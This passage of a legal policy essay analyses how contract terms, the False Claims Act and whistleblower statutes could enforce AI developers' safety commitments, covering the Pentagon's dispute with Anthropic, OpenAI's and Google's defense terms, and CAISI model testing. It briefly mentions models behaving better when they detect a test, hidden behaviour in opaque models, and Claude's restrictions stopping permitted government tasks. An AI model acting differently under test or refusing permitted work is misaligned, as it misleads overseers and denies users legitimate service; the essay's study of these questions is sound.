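OpenAI probably has no contractual duty to maintain its safety stack, since it says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack. A company with full discretion over its classifiers can weaken them without breaching its contract, and need not tell its customer unless another term requires it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was willing to let the company build its own safety stack, which also suggests that the stack is permitted rather than required.

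Cloud-only deployment is more likely to be an actual contract term, because it describes how OpenAI delivers the service. But it mainly protects OpenAI from having to deliver the model in another way. If OpenAI later put a model on a military drone, it would presumably be because the Pentagon had asked for one, so the Pentagon would have no reason to object. The same is true of a model with its guardrails off. OpenAI has told the public it won't supply one, but without a matching contract term, that is another voluntary commitment.

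The commitment to assign cleared staff is the term most likely to lead to a false claim, since the Pentagon may be paying for their work. If OpenAI billed for safety researchers it never assigned, that would be ordinary billing fraud.

Even if OpenAI had discretion over whether to run its classifiers, it would be making a false statement if it told officials they were running after switching them off. The relator would still have to prove that the statement was material, which could be difficult when the customer had been asking developers for fewer limits.

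### When the government breaks a use restriction

Suppose the Pentagon uses OpenAI's model for surveillance that the March terms forbid. When OpenAI next bills the Pentagon, it is charging for a service it provided, and the invoice doesn't mislead the Pentagon, which knows how it used the model. A relator can't sue the Pentagon instead, because she would be suing the government on the government's behalf.

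OpenAI says it could terminate its defense agreement if the government violated the terms, as with any contract. It might also be able to sue for breach, although a company that wants more government work has good reasons not to.

A forbidden use by the military could make a developer's invoice false only if the developer had a related duty of its own. For example, an agreement might require OpenAI to look for forbidden uses and report them to an inspector general. If OpenAI billed for that monitoring without doing it, a relator would have a case. OpenAI says its cloud deployment lets it check independently that the military respects OpenAI's limits, but none of the published terms requires it to check.

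If section 4701 covers the agreement, an employee who reports the government's breach has a better chance of protection, because the statute doesn't require the wrongdoer to be her employer. If officials used the model for illegal surveillance, that could be a violation of law related to a defense contract, and she could report it to the inspector general.

The weakness of OpenAI's restrictions helps her, because most of them restate existing law, so an official who breaks one has probably also broken the law. The March term on purchased data may go further than the law does, so violating it might be only a breach of contract, which the statute doesn't list. She would then have to argue that the officials had abused their authority. The FCA's retaliation provision would be little help, because she wouldn't be trying to stop fraud on the government.

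Her employer might want to silence her to please its customer. Section 4701 forbids a reprisal even if a defense official requested it, unless the official had the authority to order it and left the company no choice. That rule could matter because the Pentagon has objected when a developer merely questioned how the military was using its model.

### What the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence of which safety terms the military will accept. Judge Rita Lin recounts the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, often through companies that built it into their own products. These companies agreed to a special usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign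 intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The two restrictions were written terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, and it couldn't see the military's prompts. While the restrictions were in place, the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and didn't identify it as a supply chain risk.

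In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that a vendor should not have a veto over lawful military operations. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its contracts for AI services.

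Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the second threat implied Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to a court order published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

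Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He objected to the restrictions, Anthropic's statements to the press, and its supposed demand for a role in approving operations. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to the use.

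### What the courts decided

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The first law, section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, not an open disagreement over contract terms. Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new version. Hegseth had also failed to explain why less drastic measures wouldn't work.

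Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She relied partly on Hegseth's announcement, in which he accused the company of "arrogance." The government conceded that no statute authorized his order forbidding contractors to do business with Anthropic.

By then, the government's main argument was that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to put unwanted behavior into a later version of Claude. Its lawyers said that AI models are too large and "opaque" to evaluate like a piece of hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The worry is reasonable because nobody can inspect a model well enough to rule out hidden behavior, but as Lin noted, it applies to other developers' models too.

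The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, by two votes to one, when it reviewed the designation under the 2018 law. That law defines supply chain risk more broadly, to include the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the person doesn't need a bad motive. The ruling depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic couldn't switch off a deployed model, but it shaped Claude's behavior through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions.

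Katsas also took seriously the possibility that an overly constrained model could shut down during a military operation. Claude's built-in restrictions had already stopped it more than once from doing tasks for government users (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one case that Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

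In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive because it appears in the law next to words like "sabotage". She didn't think Congress had meant to cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on its product. She also warned that the company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being treated as a national security threat.

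The two rulings are compatible on the statutes, because the statutes' definitions differ, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252. The rulings differ on the Pentagon's motive. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI safety. Lin's explanation seems to fit the evidence better. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close," which he would be unlikely to write if he suspected Anthropic of sabotage.

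On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. In the meantime, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. After Lin's ruling, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

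Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to accept its terms. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice." A developer that wants a use restriction therefore has to persuade a customer that can buy from its competitors, and under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, it may lose more than that one contract if it insists on the restriction.

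The Pentagon might still accept contract terms that impose duties on developers. One of its complaints in the dispute was that Anthropic might change Claude's guardrails without telling it. A duty to give notice of every significant change would address that complaint and would also reveal weakened safeguards. But the Pentagon was worried about models that refuse too much, so if a developer secretly weakened a filter, a relator might struggle to prove that the Pentagon would have withheld payment.

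The government also kept working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model that can help find weaknesses in software. Anthropic supported some of this work at no cost to its national security customers, so the FCA would probably not apply to that part.

### What other developers accepted

Google's classified agreement gives the Pentagon more freedom than OpenAI's, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The contract, as quoted in eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Lawyers usually write "shall not" to create a duty, so "should not" may only state what the parties expect. Google also has no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

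One reported term does bind Google, requiring it to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Fulfilling this duty could make the model less safe. If Google agreed to remove a filter, secretly kept it and billed as though it had complied, a relator could argue that the invoices were false. The FCA enforces whatever the government paid for, even if that is a model with fewer safeguards. A relator would also have a hard time suing Google for weakening a filter at the Pentagon's request.

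xAI agreed in February to put its Grok model on classified systems, but neither side has published the safety terms. Warren asked the Pentagon how xAI's terms differ from those of the eight agreements in May. She also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies narrower language that it had refused to offer Anthropic.

### Terms that outsiders can't read

The full details of Google's contract are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Warren wrote that the Pentagon had ignored earlier requests and disclosed little about the agreements beyond the permission for lawful use. She asked for the full text of all eight by July 20. The public has no way of knowing whether any of them contain strong duties for the developer, such as giving notice of weakened safeguards.

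Secrecy is a problem even for people inside the company, because an engineer with clearance to work on a model may not be allowed to read the contract. To report a breach of a classified term, she would need to find someone with both the right clearance and a need to know. Even recipients the statute permits, such as her company's compliance officer, a congressional aide or a GAO investigator, might not qualify. The Defense Department's inspector general is probably her safest choice, because that office has cleared investigators and can receive classified complaints.

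An employee could also lose whistleblower protection if her report concerns an intelligence agency. OpenAI says the Pentagon assured it that agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement. If the NSA used them anyway and an OpenAI employee reported it, the Pentagon's breach could itself bring her report within the exclusion in section 4701, because her information would be about an intelligence agency's activities.

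## Agreements for government testing of AI models

The Pentagon pays AI developers under agreements that are mostly not public. CAISI's agreements to test developers' models are just as inaccessible to the public, but they don't seem to involve any payment. CAISI often sees a model before any customer does, so it may be the first part of the government that a developer has a reason to mislead.

### What is public about the agreements

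Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. Each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The companies also agreed to joint research with the institute on measuring and reducing risks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding.

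CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson called the revised versions "updated MOUs", so the earlier deals with Anthropic and OpenAI are apparently still memoranda of understanding.

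Under these agreements, developers often give CAISI a model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what it can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests happen in classified settings. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST reports that CAISI and its British counterpart found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and that both companies then made improvements.

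Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directed agencies to design a separate, voluntary testing framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House finished the framework on August 3 but did not disclose the document or its testing metrics. It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered.

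| Agreement | Legal form | What the developer provides | Withdrawal | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, August 2024 | Memoranda of understanding | Access to major new models before and after release, and joint research | Not stated | None mentioned |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, renegotiated by May 2026 | Updated memoranda | Presumably similar access; the full terms are not public | Not stated | None mentioned |
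| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, May 2026 | "Agreements" | Access before and after release, often with safeguards reduced | Not stated | None mentioned |
| White House framework, August 2026 | Unpublished | Under the executive order, up to 30 days' early access | Voluntary under the order | None mentioned |

By October the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes its work for the framework and a plan to have three of its senior officials report to the White House.

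### How voluntary the testing is

None of the announcements explains how a developer could leave its agreement. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, assumes that AI companies can walk away from voluntary tests at any time and therefore argues for mandatory ones. Third Way also doubts that CAISI can assess models reliably on a budget of $15 million.

In practice, a developer might be afraid to leave a testing agreement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the new framework voluntary "in name only." On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for permission to release the model widely.

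The think tank is probably right that developers now feel they need approval. But such pressure is a poor substitute for a contract in enforcing safety commitments. An employee whose company cheats on a test has no contract term to cite, and the government can relax the pressure for reasons unrelated to safety. The executive order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

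### Why the False Claims Act has little to act on

Suppose the developer in the invented case sends its model to CAISI before selling it to anyone. It tells the testers that they have the version it plans to release, but their version has a much stricter biological weapons filter than customers will get. CAISI concludes that the model is safe enough. The developer has deceived the government about a serious danger but has probably not violated the FCA.

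The developer has not requested money or property, so it has made no false claim that could be penalized, and there are no damages to triple. Even if the government wasted its testers' salaries on the wrong model, as a relator could argue, it paid that money to its own staff, and the developer never requested it.

She might do better by arguing that the developer obtained something valuable, namely permission to release the model. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument under the mail fraud statute in *Cleveland v. United States* (2000), holding that a state's unissued video poker license was not "property" because the state's interest in it was mainly regulatory. A court would probably take the same view of CAISI's approval, which isn't even formally a license.

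Another argument relies on the reverse false claim provision, which covers obligations to "transmit" property to the government as well as obligations to pay it money. If a binding agreement required a developer to hand over a copy of a model, and the developer secretly handed over a different one, a relator could argue that the developer had avoided that obligation. The argument is weak for the existing agreements, because the memoranda are reportedly not binding and letting testers use a model over the internet doesn't transfer any property. Even if the argument succeeded, the government would struggle to show a financial loss, so the developer might owe only a single penalty.

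All of this assumes that CAISI pays nothing, which the announcements imply but don't state. If CAISI bought access at the normal price per query, every bill would be a claim under the False Claims Act. A developer that charged for one model and supplied another would be committing simple fraud, although the sums would be small.

### When a misleading test leads to payment

The most promising exception is a test result that helps a developer win a paid contract. If the developer attaches CAISI's favorable findings to its proposal and an agency buys the assistant partly because of them, the developer may have obtained the contract by fraud, which could make all invoices under it false. This would resemble the allegation that Georgia Tech reported a security score for a "fictitious" environment.

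Courts have dealt with a similar arrangement in healthcare, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines a drug and other agencies pay for it. In *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences* (2017), relators alleged that Gilead had misled the FDA about which factory made an ingredient of its HIV drugs. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed. The First Circuit was stricter in *D'Agostino v. ev3* (2016), where a medical device maker had allegedly lied to win approval. The FDA had left the approval in place for years after learning of the allegations, so the court thought the relator could not show that the lies had caused the government to pay.

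A relator in an AI case would have a harder case to prove than the one in *Campie*. A company generally can't sell a new drug without the FDA's approval, so a lie that secures approval leads fairly directly to payment. No public rule requires a CAISI test before a company can sell an AI model to an agency. The relator would have to prove that the officials who bought the assistant had seen the test result and cared about it. This has become harder to prove because, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center has stopped publishing its research. The buyers may never have read CAISI's findings unless the developer supplied them or the buyers' own experts took part in the tests.

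The government might also oppose the suit. In *Campie*, the Justice Department told the Supreme Court that it would seek dismissal, partly because the case would burden the FDA with demands for documents and testimony. The department would have at least as good a reason to seek dismissal of a suit about a secret or classified AI test.

Grants could become a second exception, but so far Executive Order 14409 has only told the White House budget office to check whether grant money is available for people developing AI that detects software vulnerabilities. If such a grant required the recipient to submit its model to CAISI, a recipient that rigged the test and then drew the money could be making a false claim. However, these grants would probably suit small companies and universities better than the leading developers.

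A procurement rule that required testing would make the biggest difference. GSA's clause comes close, because it lets the government test a model it has bought, and an agency could ask CAISI to run those tests. If the developer then supplied a version specially prepared for the tests, it would be breaching a paid contract while continuing to bill under it. A court could find those invoices false, whereas the same deception of the same testers under a memorandum would involve no invoices.

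### Cooperative research agreements

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is more formal than a memorandum. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but it can't give money to the company it works with. The company can contribute the same things as well as money. NIST used CRADAs for the members of a research consortium it set up alongside the AI Safety Institute. NIST hasn't said whether any of the May 2026 testing agreements are CRADAs.

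A CRADA can create binding duties. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims held the Air Force liable for breaching one by disclosing a company's confidential information. A CRADA could also require a developer to give testers the same version of a model that it sells and to tell them about later changes.

The ban on paying the company rules out the usual kind of false claim. Two other kinds are possible, but neither has much to do with whether the model is safe. First, a laboratory can lend a company equipment, so a company that lied to obtain it may have made a false request for property. Lying to get time on a government supercomputer would be a less clear case, because computing time looks more like a service. Second, a developer that agreed to reimburse NIST for each test and then hid some of what it owed would have made a fairly ordinary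 reverse false claim.

### Employees who report that a developer misled testers

Suppose an engineer learns that her company gave CAISI the version with the stricter filter. If the company has no federal contract or grant, section 4712 doesn't protect her. A memorandum doesn't make her employer a contractor if the government doesn't buy anything or award a grant under it. The FCA's retaliation provision is unlikely to help either, because she isn't trying to stop a fraud on the Treasury.

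If the engineer's employer has only a CRADA, she can argue that section 4712 protects her, though the argument is not a strong one. The CRADA statute distinguishes these agreements from procurement contracts, but section 4712 refers to federal "contractors" without using the word "procurement." As with an OT, she could say that a binding CRADA is a contract in the ordinary sense. The company would reply that Congress meant businesses that receive federal money, since it listed contractors beside grantees.

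Her position is much stronger if the company also sells to the government, as all five of CAISI's known partners do in some form. She would still want to check which company employs her. Google, for example, has a subsidiary for government sales, and an employee of a different subsidiary might have to argue that she works for a contractor or subcontractor.

If she works for a contractor, she could report the deception as a violation of law, but the violation must be related to a federal contract. If an agency has bought the same model, she can argue that the rigged test conceals a defect in the product it bought. That would probably meet the Ninth Circuit's standard in *Kappouta*, which depends on whether the violation affects the services the contractor provides. If the company's only contract is for an unrelated product, the connection is much weaker, and she would do better to report a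 public danger, which may not have to involve a contract.

If section 4712 is the engineer's only protection, telling the CAISI scientist who ran the test, though natural, would be a mistake, because a scientist who tests models doesn't manage contracts or grants and so probably isn't on the statute's list of recipients. White House officials don't obviously qualify either, which matters because CAISI's staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The Commerce Department's inspector general and a Justice Department official authorized to receive such reports do qualify. The engineer could write to one of them first and ask that office to alert the testers.

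Under the executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are powerful enough for the framework. If the engineer's employer also works for the NSA and her report concerns the agency's role in a test, the report could fall within section 4712's exclusion for intelligence work and leave her unprotected by that section.

State law may protect the engineer where the federal statute doesn't. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it protects some employees who report violations of the act. California's broader Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a violation of a state or federal statute. CAISI could be a suitable recipient for a report under either law. The engineer would need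 to name a law that her company broke, such as the one that makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency.

### Lying to federal testers

Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of any branch of the federal government. The law applies even if the government paid nothing and lost nothing. An individual can go to prison for up to five years. The standard maximum fine for a company is $500,000, or twice what it gained from the crime if that is more. A conviction can also lead to debarment, which might worry a developer with large federal contracts more than the fine.

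The developer's statement in the hypothetical test fits this law well. The developer told CAISI that it was supplying the version it planned to release and knew this was false, and the false statement could easily have influenced the testers' conclusions. It wouldn't matter that the memorandum was not binding, because the statute itself imposes the duty not to lie.

Silence is harder to punish than a lie. The law also forbids concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but in *United States v. Safavian* (2008) the D.C. Circuit held that this is a crime only if the person had a legal duty to disclose the fact. A nonbinding memorandum probably doesn't create that duty. So a developer might be safe from prosecution if it found in its own tests that its model could help to build a biological weapon and didn't mention the tests. But if a CAISI scientist asked whether such tests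 existed and the developer said no, it would have committed a crime.

A developer also isn't lying if it meant to release the version it supplied but loosened the filter a month later, because its original statement was true. A model behaving better when it detects a test doesn't alone make the developer a liar. Prosecutors would need to show that someone knew about the problem and told the testers something false.

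A company would not normally violate section 1001 by lying to a private auditor, such as the independent auditor that companies promised to use under the White House accord. It might violate the law if it knew that an agency would rely on the auditor's report.

The largest weakness of section 1001 is that only federal prosecutors can enforce it. A relator can't sue under it or receive a share of the fine. If the administration wanted a model on the market quickly, or was on good terms with its developer, an engineer with conclusive evidence of a false statement could do little except report it. Another criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), forbids retaliation against people who give law enforcement officers truthful information about a federal crime, but again only prosecutors can enforce it.

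### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is part of its science ministry and also relies on developers' cooperation. In 2025, the British government signed voluntary, legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. American politics can affect the access these companies provide. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release but dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

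The FCA protects American federal money, so it wouldn't apply even if Britain paid for the tests. Section 4712 doesn't cover disclosures to British officials, so an American engineer who told only the British institute about a rigged test would lack its protection, even if her employer had billions of dollars in federal contracts. She could report the same danger to an American inspector general.

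Section 1001 doesn't normally cover lies to a foreign government, but a joint test could be an exception. CAISI and the British institute have worked together on OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If a developer gave the British testers false information knowing that CAISI would use it, American prosecutors could argue that the matter was within the US government's jurisdiction.

British whistleblower law is better suited to AI testing in one respect, because it protects workers whether or not their employer has a government contract. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers reports of crimes, breaches of legal obligations and dangers to health and safety. It could protect an engineer in a developer's London office who reported a rigged test to her employer, although reports to outsiders have to meet stricter conditions. She couldn't bring a qui tam suit, because Parliament abolished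 most private suits of that kind in 1951.

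## Writing enforceable safety terms, and the case against it

The hypothetical developer could weaken its filter without telling anyone and still have a respectable defense, largely because GSA's clause leaves so much open to dispute. A better contract would rule out most of the developer's arguments, but some procurement scholars doubt that AI safety rules belong in contracts at all.

### A vague promise, rewritten

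California's standard terms for buying generative AI contain a typical vague promise. Under the Department of General Services' *IT General Provisions Cloud* (2025), a contractor must ensure that its AI is "reasonably well-designed to avoid harmful, offensive, dangerous, and unlawful impact." Suppose the engineer's tests show that a filter blocks 88 percent of dangerous requests instead of 95. She can't prove that 88 percent is unreasonable, and the developer could probably find an expert to testify that it's reasonable.

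For the invented $12 million order, the agency could write this instead:

> 1. Before deploying a change to the model or its filters, the Contractor must have the tester named in this contract send the same 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons to the new version and to the version the Agency first accepted. The new version may block at most 20 fewer requests than the accepted version.
> 2. The Contractor must follow sections 3 and 4 of its Safety Framework, version 2.1, dated June 1, 2026, which this contract incorporates by reference. A later version changes this duty only if the contracting officer agrees in writing.
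> 3. The Contractor must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours after any employee learns that a deployed version fails the test in paragraph 1, or that a user has obtained help with a biological weapon from the model.
> 4. With each invoice, the Contractor's head of safety must sign this statement: "During the period this invoice covers, the Contractor complied with paragraphs 1 to 3, except as listed here."
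> 5. Compliance with paragraphs 1 to 3 is a condition of payment. The monthly price is $1 million, of which $100,000 is for the safeguards in paragraph 1. The Agency does not owe that $100,000 for any month in which a deployed version fails the test.

Paragraph 1 replaces "reasonably" with a count. If the accepted version blocked 950 requests and the new one blocks 880, the developer is in breach, however useful the change was to doctors. Each new version is compared with the accepted version, so the developer can't weaken the filter a little with each update. The size of the test matters because a drop from 95 to 88 out of 100 requests could plausibly be chance, but chance would almost never produce a drop from 950 to 880 out of 1,000.

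The developer knows how the tester will score the model but doesn't see the questions. This is close to what the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman recommends in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (2026). She objects to secret government test methods, concedes that vendors would tune their models to a fully public test, and calls for defined criteria and a process for fixing failures. An agency also needs a competent tester. In September 2026 California enacted a framework for independent organizations that assess AI models, along with a registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). An agency might eventually choose its tester from one of those lists.

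Paragraph 2 can cover promises that GSA's clause omits, such as protecting a model's weights against theft. The agency has to choose sections that contain duties, because incorporating a goal does not create a duty. Incorporating terms by reference is routine. The California Department of General Services' *Updated General Provisions to Incorporate GenAI Contract Terms* (2025) told state departments to incorporate the new AI terms by reference in every contract from February 20, 2025.

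Under paragraph 3, the deadline runs from when any employee learns of the problem, so the engineer's own measurement would start it. An agency could also add deadlines for repairs. California's cloud terms already set such deadlines for software patches. Contractors must fix a flaw immediately if attackers are exploiting it, within 30 days if it is critical but not known to be exploited, and within 90 days otherwise. The same scale would suit newly discovered ways around a filter.

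The signed statement in paragraph 4 covers a period that has already ended, so an error in it would be a false statement of fact rather than a broken promise. Drafters often miss this distinction. California's cloud terms require an attestation about secure software, but much of the required wording promises what the contractor "will" do. Under the reasoning in the Detroit transport case, such promises might not support a fraud claim. The list of exceptions protects honest companies, since a company that discloses a failed test has not lied about it. Naming the signer also makes knowledge easier to prove. A head of safety who signs without asking the safety team for its results is at least arguably reckless.

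Paragraph 5 calls compliance a condition of payment. Under *Escobar*, that label is useful evidence of materiality but doesn't prove it, and a stronger label wouldn't either. An early draft of the California Department of General Services' AI terms, *Generative AI ITGP*, let the state treat undisclosed use of generative AI as a "breach", and the final text says "material breach." The extra word may help the state end a contract, but a court hearing a fraud case would still ask what officials do when they discover such breaches.

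The separate price is stronger evidence. A false certificate would make the agency pay $1 million for a month when it owed $900,000, so the developer could hardly argue that the falsehood had no influence on payment. The price also gives the engineer's lawyers the damages figure they lacked, which is $100,000 for each of the nine months. But the developer will argue that the agency can't have lost more than that. The figure must also be a fair estimate of what the safeguards are worth, since courts don't enforce contract terms that merely punish. And if the agency pays the full price after the developer admits a failure in a certificate, it undermines its own clause.

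This wording works best when the developer sells directly to the agency. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), responding to GSA's June draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement explained that most contractors only build on or use someone else's model and can't force its developer to change its standard terms or reveal how the model works. The group asked for a safe harbor when a developer refuses to cooperate. A narrower safe harbor would be fairer to the government. It would protect a reseller that obtains the developer's signed certificate and has no reason to doubt it. If the certificate were false, the developer would have made a false statement that caused a false claim, and a relator could sue the developer, which controls the filter.

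### The case for using procurement

An agency can add terms to its own contracts without waiting for a legislature. California's AI terms took effect the day the state announced them. GSA took most of 2026 to finish its clause, but bills in Congress had still not become law by then.

Supporters also point to the government's size as a customer. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) calls procurement one of "the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior." The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) calls it "the first line of defense" for responsible AI in the public sector.

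The government's size as a buyer gives it less leverage over the leading AI developers than over most contractors. Tillipman notes that federal contracts are only a small fraction of these developers' commercial revenue, and she questions whether the developers will accept demanding terms. But a developer usually has one safety program for a model that it sells to everyone, so a contract that made it follow its safety framework would also protect people who have nothing to do with the government.

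The best argument for combining contract terms with the FCA is that agencies can't see most breaches. An official who uses the assistant every day can't tell that someone raised a threshold, but the engineer knows it from her work. The risk that she might sue could also deter the developer from hiding the change. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, cites a 2019 study of healthcare providers by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis as evidence that whistleblower suits deter fraud. Deterrence is less certain in AI, where developers haven't spent decades watching competitors pay large settlements, as healthcare companies have.

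### Contracts reach only the companies that sign them

In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) argues that "regulation by contract" is a poor substitute for law. Contracts bind only the parties, the public has no say in them, and officials can rewrite them whenever they like. Enforcement usually comes after the harm. She points out that public backlash, rather than formal legal review, led to OpenAI's March amendments on surveillance.

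Her main examples are use restrictions, where the government interprets the limits on its own conduct. A duty on the developer is better suited to a contract because the government has a reason to enforce it against someone else. Some enforcement can also come before the harm, since the rewritten term requires the test before the agency receives the new version.

Her objection still holds against replacing legislation with contracts. A developer that sells nothing to the government has no contract to break, and a purchase of one chatbot is a weak basis for rules about every model a company trains. Even if a contract included such rules, a relator might struggle to show that the agency would have stopped paying for the chatbot because of a breach involving an unrelated internal model. But the objection gives agencies little reason to leave safety terms out of contracts they are signing anyway.

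### Vaguer promises and fewer sellers

Strict enforcement could make developers promise less. If an agency can incorporate a developer's safety framework into a contract and a relator can then sue over it, the developer's lawyers will want the next version to say "aim to" instead of "will." The public would lose a clear standard for judging the company, including its work for other customers.

Contractors have already asked for softer wording. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement wanted contractors to owe only "commercially reasonable efforts" when they depend on a developer for information or commitments. It also warned that GSA's June draft could discourage contractors from using AI. After GSA published the final version, another industry group, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, told Will that parts of it might still hamper technology companies trying to sell to the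 government.

Agencies can reduce the first problem by writing the most important duties themselves. The 1,000-request test doesn't depend on the developer's framework, so a developer couldn't escape it by making the framework vaguer. If every agency used the same test, a developer also couldn't avoid it by choosing a more lenient agency.

It is harder to stop companies from refusing to sell. An agency that insists on strict terms may have to accept a worse model or go without one. Small companies also have more to fear from triple damages than large ones do. Tillipman expects the fixed parts of GSA's March draft to burden small and midsize AI companies most, while large ones absorb the cost or negotiate around it. A short list of measurable duties should cost less to follow than a long clause full of "reasonable efforts", but the tests would still cost money.

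### Buyers who lack expertise

Most contracting officers know more about prices and delivery dates than about language models. Albert Sanchez-Graells, who studies UK procurement, argues that public buyers are badly placed to act as gatekeepers for AI. A review in Jotwell explains that this role requires them to turn principles such as fairness and safety into workable contract terms. An article presented at the Law and Technology Workshop finds similar problems in American state agencies, which have little bargaining power, know less than their vendors and rely too much on generic templates.

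According to Tillipman, the best defense of GSA's sweeping March draft was that most agencies lack the skill to negotiate anything better. She would rather build that skill than use one overloaded clause to make up for the lack of it. Her list of what to keep includes testing rights, incident reporting and controls on changes to the model, all of which would help with safety.

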